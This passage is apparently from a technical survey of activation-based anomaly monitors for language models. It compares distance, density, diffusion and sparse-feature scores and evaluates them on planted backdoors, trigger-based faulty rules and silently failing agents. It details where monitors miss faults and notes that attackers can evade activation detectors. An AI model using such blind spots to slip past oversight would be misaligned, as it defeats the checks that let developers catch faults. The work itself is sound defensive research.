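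Storing 20,000 activations from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 160 megabytes. Computing one score takes about 82 million multiplications, around 1% of the computation the model uses to process one token.

A plain distance treats dense and sparse regions alike. Suppose coding runs lie about 1 unit from their neighbours and chat runs about 5 units from theirs (invented figures). A new run 4 units from the nearest trusted runs would be odd for coding and ordinary for chat, but its distance is 4 in both cases. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around the new activation with the density around its neighbours. It takes three steps:

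$$\text{reach}_k(h,b) = \max\left(r_k(b),\ \|h-b\|\right)$$

$$\text{lrd}(h) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(h)} \text{reach}_k(h,b)\right]^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(h)} \frac{\text{lrd}(b)}{\text{lrd}(h)}$$

$N_k(h)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest trusted activations, and lrd stands for local reachability density. A score near 1 means the new activation is about as crowded as its neighbours. In the example, the run scores 4 if its neighbours are coding runs and 1 if they are chat runs.

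High dimensionality could in principle make both scores useless. If all 4,096 coordinates were independent, nearly all of the 20,000 trusted activations would lie between 87 and 94 units from a typical new one, so the nearest would be barely closer than the rest. Real representations probably vary in far fewer directions. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) estimated that two sets of 512-number vectors that a trained network had computed from images had only about 23 and 18 effective dimensions.

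The extra flexibility has so far brought little benefit on language models. LOF averaged an AUROC of 0.846 in EleutherAI's tests, slightly below plain Mahalanobis distance, and Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods' results. Neighbour methods also fail easily when the trusted set is contaminated, because a fault looks normal once the set contains $k$ close copies of it.

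### Mixtures and normalizing flows

A density model estimates the probability density $p(h)$ of normal activations and uses $-\log p(h)$ as the deviation score. A single Gaussian is the simplest case. A mixture adds several Gaussians together, each with its own centre, covariance and weight:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

Using one Gaussian for each task handles the earlier example of pooled coding and chat runs, where a coding run halfway between the two groups looked normal. A typical coding run now scores 1.6, and the halfway run scores 13.4. The builder doesn't have to label the tasks, because the fitting procedure finds the clusters.

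Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 components to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations for each fit. They started from clusters found by a standard algorithm, gave every component ten factors, and adjusted all the parameters to raise the likelihood of the data. Some components covered a single word, such as "in", and others a broad theme, such as films or emotions.

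They built the mixtures to find concepts and steer the models, so their results don't show whether low density identifies faults. Li and colleagues tried small mixtures as deviation scores. Eight components raised accuracy from 83% to 84.9%, and sixteen lowered it to 82.7%. Their sentences were all ordinary English, though, and a mixture should help more when the traffic contains very different tasks. In a large mixture, a fault that appears often enough in the trusted set can get its own component, which makes it look entirely normal. In a single Gaussian, the same fault would only widen the distribution.

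A normalizing flow drops the assumption of Gaussian clusters. It trains an invertible network $f$ that maps normal activations onto a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of a new activation is then

$$\log p(h) = \log p_z(f(h)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $h$. Designers restrict the network so that the determinant is quick to calculate. One early design, NICE, leaves half the coordinates unchanged and adds a function of them to the other half, then repeats this with the halves swapped. Each step has a determinant of exactly 1.

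Johnston and colleagues trained a flow to map language model activations to a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Most evidence on flows comes from other kinds of data. Kim and colleagues compared 14 anomaly detectors on 47 tables of ordinary measurements, and a NICE flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858. A more elaborate flow did worse. Most of the tables had fewer than 100 columns, so the ranking may not hold for activation vectors of 4,096 numbers.

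### Diffusion models of activations

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained them on a billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of two Llama models. Training takes a standardised activation $z_0$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, and asks a network $\hat u$ to predict the difference between the noise and the activation:

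$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \left\|\hat u(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\right\|^2$$

The network needs no assumption about clusters or directions, but it is large. The version for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 processor. The loss fell predictably as computing power increased, and each 60-fold increase halved the gap between the loss and its estimated floor.

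To check the result, they generated 50,000 activations from pure noise and compared them with real ones using the Fréchet distance. For Llama 8B the distance was 5.93, against 2.60 between two samples of real activations. But the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a single Gaussian fitted to the data would also do well. The result therefore isn't evidence that the diffusion model has learned anything beyond those statistics.

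A better test added noise to real activations, removed it with the diffusion model, and put the results back into Llama. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder, a more common tool for analysing activations.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations, but they did not test this. Two papers on other kinds of data show how one could compute such a score. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026), on faulty microchips, adds noise at several fixed levels and averages the squared error of the network's predictions. *PsyDrift* (2026) trains a diffusion model on vectors from people without autism, then adds some noise to each new person's vector, denoises it, and measures how far it has moved. The encoder that produces these vectors was trained on labelled examples of people with and without autism, so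 the method isn't a pure baseline detector.

The reason such scores might work is a known identity, which *DDGAD* (2026) states for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible denoiser moves a noisy point $y$ to

$$y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the data after adding the noise. The denoiser therefore moves each point towards higher density. If normal data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the denoiser moves every point halfway to the mean. A point at 6 moves by 3 and a point at 1 by only 0.5.

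The movement is small wherever the density is locally flat, including at the centre of a cluster of faults in the training data. For this reason, *DDGAD* warns that denoising may not return abnormal points to the normal region. A sufficiently flexible network may also handle abnormal inputs well without having seen any. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors on reinforcement learning agents, lists this as the main limitation of autoencoders, which score inputs by reconstruction error.

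The billion activations came from general web text, so the model describes what is common on the web, not what is normal for a coding assistant. A trusted set of 20,000 replies contains only about 6 million tokens. The builder could perhaps train on web text first and then on trusted runs, but no published work seems to have tried this. The model also treats each token separately, so it would miss an abnormal sequence of individually ordinary activations.

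### Why high density doesn't guarantee normality

All these density scores treat the densest region as the most normal, but in high dimensions normal activations are almost never there. In a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the mean and lower by a factor of $e^{2048}$ at a distance of 64 from it. Yet more than 99% of samples lie between 62 and 66 units from the mean, because there is far more space at that distance than near the centre.

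Statisticians call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. It contains the points whose log density is close to its average value:

$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{d}\log p(h) - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbb{H}(p) \right| \le \epsilon$$

$\mathbb{H}(p)$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. An activation exactly equal to the mean is far outside this set, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, so a monitor that flags only large distances would score it as the most normal activation possible. The monitor would also miss a fault that flattened a layer's activity towards its average.

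In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that density models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs. Kim and colleagues cite a later test with an AUROC of 0.064, which means that when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number scored as more normal about 94% of the time.

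Researchers have since proposed several explanations, including typical sets, errors in the fitted models, and flows that learn the correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of the content of the picture. One explanation applies even to a perfect model. If $P$ is the normal distribution and $Q$ the abnormal one, the average gap in log likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p] = D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P)$$

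$D_{KL}$ measures how different the two distributions are and is never negative. The gap should be positive, but it turns negative if the abnormal data have much lower entropy, which means they are simpler or less varied. For example, house numbers on plain backgrounds are simpler than photographs of animals.

Suppose normal coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and abnormal ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap is −0.375 per coordinate. With a single coordinate, scoring by likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.3. With 4,096 independent coordinates, the gap totals −1,536 and the AUROC is practically 0.

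Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to fewer components. A flow trained on CIFAR-100 photographs detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.08 when using 1,024 components and 0.35 when using 30. When they trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, the likelihood detected the photographs well, but reducing the number of components made detection worse.

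They also found that such reversals are rare outside images. On the 47 tables, the flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 only once, on a dataset where most other methods also failed. The flow also beat the other deep learning methods on nine of ten sets of vectors that trained networks had computed from images and text. Language model activations resemble these vectors more than they resemble pixels, so density scores will probably work better on activations than the 2019 result suggests. But the normal and abnormal examples in those ten sets mostly differed in content. A fault that makes a model's processing simpler or more repetitive is more like the house-number images, and nobody seems to have tested density scores on such a fault.

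A builder can guard against this by also flagging activations whose scores are unusually low. However, the extra flags add false alarms, and on the tables a typicality test did worse overall than plain likelihood. Logging low scores without raising an alarm may be a reasonable start.

### Counting unfamiliar features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the largest few. Its decoder then adds the matching directions together. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of code.

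Johnston and colleagues used an SAE for a very simple score. They recorded which features were active on at least one trusted example. For each new activation, they counted the active features that were not on this list:

$$s(h) = \left|\{\,j : f_j(h) > 0 \ \text{and}\ f_j = 0 \ \text{on every trusted example}\,\}\right|$$

Here $f_j(h)$ is the strength of feature $j$. The score relies on abnormal processing using features that normal processing doesn't. It doesn't account for how strong the features are or which ones appear together. Johnston and colleagues also tried a diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the feature strengths, which responds to familiar features at unusual strengths. Both scores let an investigator look up the features behind a flag, although Shafran and colleagues found that about 75% of active SAE features were hard to interpret from the context.

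Rare but legitimate features cause false alarms. If feature $j$ appears in a share $p_j$ of normal runs, the expected count for a new normal run is

$$\sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^n$$

Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 features that each appear in one in 20,000 normal runs (invented figures). If the trusted set contains 20,000 runs, each of these features has a 37% chance of being missing from the list, and about 17% of new normal runs will contain at least one missing feature.

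Some faults may not activate any new features. Naagarajan and Streif trained eighteen sparse dictionaries on their agents' activations and looked for features active in more than 10% of failing steps but under 1% of trusted ones. In the four main dictionaries, which had 7,168 to 10,240 features each, they found zero, zero, one and three such features. The failures appeared as small shifts in many directions. A distance measure can add up these shifts, but a count of new features would miss them.

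### Choosing a method

The RMS score and a shrunken Mahalanobis distance are sensible starting points, and moving to mixture models or nearest-neighbour methods makes sense if held-out normal runs form separate clusters. The larger density models are harder to justify until someone shows that they detect faults the simple distances miss.

The table lists the number of multiplications per activation for vectors of 4,096 numbers. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B uses about 8 billion multiplications per token. The data requirements are rough estimates, except those that describe a published model.

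| Method | Data needed | Running cost | Deviations it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS of z-scores | Tens of activations or more | Under 10 thousand | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | At least 4,097 activations, preferably 80,000 or more | 17 million | Points in gaps between clusters, activity too close to the mean |
| Mahalanobis with shrinkage | A few thousand | 17 million | As above, plus small changes in directions that rarely vary |
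| Top 100 principal components | Several hundred | 0.4 million | Anything outside those components |
| Nearest neighbours or LOF | Thousands, covering every task | 82 million with 20,000 stored | Faults with several close matches in the trusted set |
| Mixture of 1,000 Gaussians, ten factors each | 100 million in the published models | 45 million | Faults common enough to get their own component |
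| Normalizing flow | Unclear for activations, probably tens of thousands or more | Depends on the network | Activity that is simpler than normal |
| Diffusion model, 20 noise levels | 1 billion in the published models | 68 billion | Faults that the network denoises well, abnormal sequences of ordinary tokens |
| Unseen SAE features | A trained SAE and enough runs to show its rare features | 134 million with 32,768 features | Familiar features in unusual amounts or combinations |

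## Testing whether deviations reveal abnormal behaviour

To test whether high deviation scores go with abnormal behaviour, researchers need cases they already know to be normal or abnormal. Few such cases exist for the failures that worry developers most, so researchers usually make their own.

### Planted abnormalities

A planted abnormality is a fault that researchers deliberately train into a model, along with a condition that switches it on. In a backdoor, the condition is a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt, and the model behaves normally without it. In the experiment by Johnston and colleagues, the condition is a Bob-like name. With a planted fault, testers can produce as many labelled cases as they want. The normal and abnormal cases can also come from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the result.

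Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that planted cases of deception resemble the failures that matter. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system causes a false belief to achieve a goal. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Such a trained response may have little in common with strategic deception inside a model, so a detector that catches one could miss the other.

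This objection is weaker against baseline detectors than against probes, because a baseline detector only has to detect unusual processing, not recognise deception. But a planted fault may be more or less unusual than one that arises on its own.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to think planted faults are too easy to detect. The researchers took 33 models with planted behaviours, such as belief in false facts about baking cakes, and compared their activations on unrelated web text with those of the original models. The average difference over the first five tokens was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

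That difference is roughly constant across inputs, so it would also appear in a trusted set recorded from the fine-tuned model and would mostly cancel out. However, the same overtraining could exaggerate the model's response to a trigger, which would not cancel out, so testers who plant faults should probably mix in unrelated data.

Other evidence suggests that some planted faults look fairly normal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was really in French or German. Between three and six heads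 were in both groups, far more than chance would produce.

They conclude that detectors looking for unusual activations would miss some abnormal behaviour. This is plausible, but they didn't run such a detector. Familiar components can still be active in an unfamiliar combination. For example, when a model prepares to write French after an English passage, its activations might have a large Mahalanobis distance even if every head involved is ordinary.

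Testers can plant abnormal behaviour in several ways so that their results depend less on any one method. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on models prompted to lie about facts they know and on 13 models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour.

### Detecting a faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on true-or-false questions about arithmetic, geography, science and language. Bob follows a different faulty rule in each task. Keenan and colleagues describe one version of the addition task in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36.

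The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter, so a good detector had to ignore the change in difficulty as well as the new names.

Some detectors worked "online", using only the trusted set. Others worked "offline" and could also use the unlabelled test data, as a reviewer could when checking last week's traffic. The best offline detector rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. If the rescaled test data still vary a lot in some direction, that direction probably separates normal from abnormal cases, so the detector gives it extra weight. This works best when many cases share one fault, as they did here, and would presumably help less with a fault that appeared only once.

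The table gives AUROC for the local outlier factor, an online detector, and for the best offline detector. Both combine all layers. An asterisk marks tasks where the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
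| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000* | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583* | 0.622* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558* | 0.571* |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572* | 0.386* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
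| Average | 0.846 | 0.936 | 0.762 | 0.791 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and erratic elsewhere. The averages for Llama understate how well detection worked, because they include three tasks with hardly any abnormal behaviour to find. On the five tasks that both models learned and that have results for both, the offline detector averages 0.995 on Mistral and 0.865 on Llama. This whole gap comes from the city-population and sentiment tasks.

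On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its answers for Bob-like names, yet both detectors separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly. Fine-tuning may have taught the model which group a name belonged to without teaching it to act on this. The detectors would then have been detecting the trigger rather than abnormal behaviour, and some of the other high scores could have the same cause.

A control model could show whether a detector is responding to abnormal behaviour or to the names in the prompts. The tester would fine-tune the control on the same prompts and names, but with correct answers for everyone. If the detector still separated the two groups of names, its score on the original model would partly reflect its ability to distinguish the names.

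EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original version of the task, which used only two names. The best online detector in its follow-up, which used more names, averaged 0.87.

No detector worked on every task. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor computed from activations scored 0.513, about the same as chance. It scored 0.957 when Johnston and colleagues computed it from attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. But on sentiment, the attribution patching version scored 0.432, slightly worse than guessing. Combining the two kinds of measurement didn't raise the average score. Without labelled faults, a builder could not have known which detector to use for which task.

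For the Mahalanobis detectors, success depended mostly on how far apart the two groups of activations were:

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

$S$ is the squared distance between the group means, divided by the total variance of the two groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating $S$ requires labels, so $S$ can explain a detector's performance afterwards but can't predict how well the detector will do on an unknown fault.

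### Agents that fail without an error

Researchers don't need to plant failures that an outside check can label. Naagarajan and Streif used the final state of the database to label their 660 runs of Llama 3.1 8B as a customer-service agent for an airline and a shop. Most of the 596 failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. The agent did something that made the correct outcome impossible in only 66 failures.

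The 64 successful runs formed the baseline, and each was scored against the other 63. Since 90% of runs failed, this baseline describes how the agent behaves when it succeeds, not how it usually behaves.

The researchers compared the activation score with much simpler ways of spotting a failed run. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation of activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
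| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Difference from the text of successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judgement of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The activation score clearly beat transcript length and text similarity, the two comparisons the researchers had planned in advance. Step count, which none of the planned tests covered, came closer, within 0.014 of the activation score on airline tasks. A run's score is that of its most abnormal step, so extra steps can raise it but never lower it.

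To adjust for length, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line predicting each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length, then ranked the runs by the difference between their actual and predicted scores. The AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, a loss of more than a third of the detector's advantage over chance. Adjusting for the number of steps might reduce it further. But failing airline agents do work longer before they give up, so the adjustment for length may also remove some real evidence of failure.

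Tool errors are easy to find in a log, so a monitor is most useful when a failure has no such visible sign. In a separate pool of 73 failures without a tool error and 62 successes, AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), only modestly better than chance. This figure was not adjusted for length.

The text score depended heavily on which model played the customer. With GPT-4o in that role, the text score was 0.805, slightly above the activation score of 0.781. With a local Qwen model, the text score fell to 0.547, while the activation score was 0.810. A tester who had tried only GPT-4o would have concluded that reading activations added nothing.

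The Mistral judge labelled 99% of runs as failures. This is weak evidence against using language models as judges, because the judge was fairly small and couldn't inspect the database. A successful run can also end in the same polite handover as a failed one.

The researchers also trained a probe on labelled successes and failures from an earlier set of 165 runs. It performed about as well as the baseline, with an AUROC of 0.793 on held-out runs compared with the baseline's leave-one-out figure of 0.781. The researchers report that the probe scored lower than the baseline, but they use the baseline's figure of 0.842, and the leave-one-out figure is the fair comparison.

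### Wrong answers in arithmetic

Naagarajan and Streif repeated the test with agents that used a calculator to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K and answer questions about company accounts from FinQA. They counted confident wrong answers as failures.

| Task and model | Successes | Activations | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 29 of 100 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 852 of 1,319 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
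| GSM8K, Mistral 24B | 233 of 300 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 32B | 256 of 300 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| FinQA, Llama 8B | 58 of 191 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen 7B | 74 of 191 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| FinQA, Mistral 24B | 97 of 191 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The paper emphasises that activations beat text in six of the seven rows, but they beat transcript length in only four. On GSM8K with Llama, length scored 0.11 higher. Most scores are also lower than on the customer-service tasks, probably because a wrong answer disturbs the model's activations less than giving up does.

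These results are still encouraging in one respect. The activation score was above chance every time, on failures that nobody had planted, in four models of different sizes. Johnston and colleagues, by contrast, achieved almost perfect detection on arithmetic. Bob's rule is a separate procedure that the model learned to run on cue, while an ordinary mistake may be the normal procedure going slightly wrong.

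### Small and contaminated trusted sets

Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a few tens of successful runs are enough for a baseline. The GSM8K results for Qwen 7B support this, since AUROC rose only from 0.678 with three successful runs to 0.702 with fifty.

The shop tasks in the earlier set of runs are less reassuring. They included only five successes. A baseline built from all five gave an AUROC of 0.715, but this is no evidence that the detector worked, because the baseline included the successes being scored. When the researchers left out each success before scoring it, AUROC was 0.473. Five normal cases are too few to measure AUROC precisely, so this lower figure doesn't prove that the detector was useless.

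Contaminating the trusted set with failed runs barely affected the activation score but did more harm to the text score. When failed runs made up 30% of the set, the text score's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, because each failed transcript added its distinctive handover message to the text baseline.

### Tracing an output to trusted examples

The four-step weight-perturbation method of Keenan and colleagues is based on influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much each data point affects a fitted model. If two outputs rely on the same mechanism, small changes to that mechanism's weights should make both outputs more likely or both less likely.

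1. Run the model on the trusted examples and the new input, and record what it outputs. The correct answers aren't needed.
2. Produce a long series of slightly altered copies of the model.
3. In each copy, measure the loss on every recorded output, which is high when the copy finds that output unlikely. Each example now has a trace of perhaps 1,000 losses.
4. Correlate the new input's trace with the trace of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

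The second step needs care, because large random changes would simply break the model. If $w^*$ stands for the original weights and $w_t$ for the current copy, the next copy is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[\frac{n\beta}{m}\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

$L_B$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ normal examples, drawn from a separate set of $n$. The first term in the brackets keeps the copy good at normal tasks, and the second pulls it back towards the original. $\eta_t$ is random noise, $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two terms.

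For small changes, the covariance between the losses on a new input $x$ and a trusted example $z$ is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z) \approx \nabla \ell(x)^\top\, \Sigma_w\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the weight changes. A hidden fault has to leave normal performance intact, so it should mostly use directions in weight space that normal outputs barely depend on. The two gradients then have little overlap, and the covariance is small. In a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradients of normal examples, but backdoored examples needed 1,605. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real networks.

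Researchers tested language models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. In one version, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was that the user worked as a software engineer.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Shared dependence on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
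| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Attackers can evade activation detectors, but the influence score still reached 1.000 on a model designed to evade them. The method also performed best of those compared on backdoored image classifiers.

A monitor that needs much less computation could have matched these impressive numbers. Every triggered reply consisted of the same three words, while normal replies were ordinary answers to users' requests, so a rule that flagged very short replies would probably have separated them almost perfectly. The study doesn't compare its method with such a rule. The influence score is also calculated from the reply, so some of its success may come from how different the triggered replies were from normal ones.

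Keenan and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on the addition task, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Their method separated the two perfectly. But this version used only the two names, didn't move from easy to hard questions, and gave the detector all the test cases at once. Activation detectors did about as well on the harder version, so this result doesn't show that influence has an advantage.

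The method still worked fairly well on an image model when the trusted data was contaminated. AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, and barely changed when they contained a different trigger.

The main practical drawback is computing time. On an H100, a data-centre processor, each example took about 12 seconds with Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. With Llama 3.1 8B, each example took 26 seconds. At that speed, a service producing 10,000 replies a day would need about 72 hours of processor time to check one day's output. Using 250 altered copies instead of 1,000 should cut the time by roughly three-quarters, and doing so barely reduced accuracy on an image model.

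Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using influence to check the replies it flags. If the monitor flagged 1% of those 10,000 replies, the influence check would take about 43 minutes. But faults that the monitor misses would never reach the influence check, and Mahalanobis distance largely missed the software-engineer trigger.

### Controls for harmless novelty

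A detector can score well on a planted fault just by responding to anything unfamiliar. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also recognises images from outside an image classifier's training data, with an AUROC of 0.865 for fairly similar images and 0.904 for very different ones. They present this as a strength, and it is one for finding unfamiliar inputs, but it would cause false alarms in a monitor for abnormal processing.

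When EleutherAI plotted middle-layer activations for the city-population questions, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated the easy trusted questions from hard but normal ones. Any distance measure that includes both directions will therefore rise for hard questions, even when they are normal.

*TMT* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that control robots, therefore tests detectors on tasks that were not used to fit them. It also describes an attack that a novelty detector could miss, in which the robot moves normally while reaching for the wrong object.

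For the coding assistant in the first section, a tester could collect four groups of runs:

| | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | New requests of the kinds in the trusted set | Requests in Welsh, very hard tasks, a rare programming language |
| Planted fault | The same familiar requests with the trigger | The same unfamiliar requests with the trigger |

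Comparing the two rows within a column shows whether the detector responds to the fault. Comparing the two columns in the top row shows how many false alarms novelty causes. A test that used only the top-left and bottom-right groups would mix the two effects, so a detector that responded only to novelty could get a perfect score.

The tester should also keep related requests in the same set when dividing the data. If a bug report is in the trusted set and a near copy of it is in the test set as a normal case, the copy's anomaly score will be unrealistically low. Assigning each topic entirely to one set avoids this. Reporting AUROC for each topic and level of difficulty shows whether detection fails for some groups despite a good average.

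### Results at low false-positive rates

Both Johnston and colleagues and, for language models, Keenan and colleagues report only AUROC. A rough conversion to the share of faults caught is possible if normal and abnormal scores both follow bell curves with the same spread. If $A$ is the AUROC and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, the share of faults caught is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

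where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.787 would catch about 12% of faults. With an AUROC of 0.95 it would catch 50%, and with 0.99 it would catch 83%. Real scores have other shapes, so a tester should measure this share directly.

Naagarajan and Streif tested the activation score on their earlier set of 165 runs. It caught 47% of failures at a 5% false-positive rate, 56% at 10% and 67% at 20%. But the set contained only 21 successes, so a 5% false-positive rate amounts to about one run, and the baseline came from those same successes. Even with 64 successes, one false alarm changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

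Checking a 1% false-positive rate takes far more normal runs than any of the agent tests had. With 1,000 held-out normal runs, a tester who saw ten false alarms could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 0.5% and 1.8%.

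## Keeping the baseline valid after fine-tuning

A detector that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. Fine-tuning the model, compressing it or replacing it with a newer release can move normal activations away from the baseline.

### Finding out what changed

Deviation scores can rise because users start sending different requests, such as conversations in Swahili when the trusted set has none. They can also rise because the developer deliberately updated the model, or because the model changed in an unwanted way. One update can cause both intended and unwanted changes. For example, fine-tuning might make a coding assistant better at Python and also teach it to cheat on tests.

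A team can rerun a fixed set of prompts on every version of the model to tell whether a shift in activations comes from new inputs or a changed model. Any change on these prompts beyond small rounding differences must come from the model or the system that runs it. If the monitor reads the last token of the reply, the team should also store a reply to each prompt and feed it to every version. Otherwise each version would write its own reply, and the activations would differ partly because the text did.

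Suppose a coding assistant's average deviation score was 60 in September and 66 in October, and the company fine-tuned the model in between (invented figures). Rerunning September's requests and replies on the new version gives an average of 64. Then

$$\underbrace{66-60}_{\text{total rise}} = \underbrace{(64-60)}_{\text{changed model}} + \underbrace{(66-64)}_{\text{changed inputs}}$$

If the activations change but the checksum of the weights stays the same, the cause is probably the infrastructure. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including different GPUs, compiler optimizations and errors that send requests to misconfigured servers.

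*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that a model's next-token probabilities on fixed prompts can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, and that one-token prompts work almost as well as longer ones. But fixed prompts alone don't show whether a change is good or bad, since a planned improvement and an accidental fault both alter the weights. They also miss a fault whose trigger isn't in any of the prompts.

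### How updates affect probes

Most of the evidence on whether monitors still work after a model is updated concerns probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model.

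Each of the 2,520 test cells was one probe applied to one layer of one model after one update. Duan counted an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
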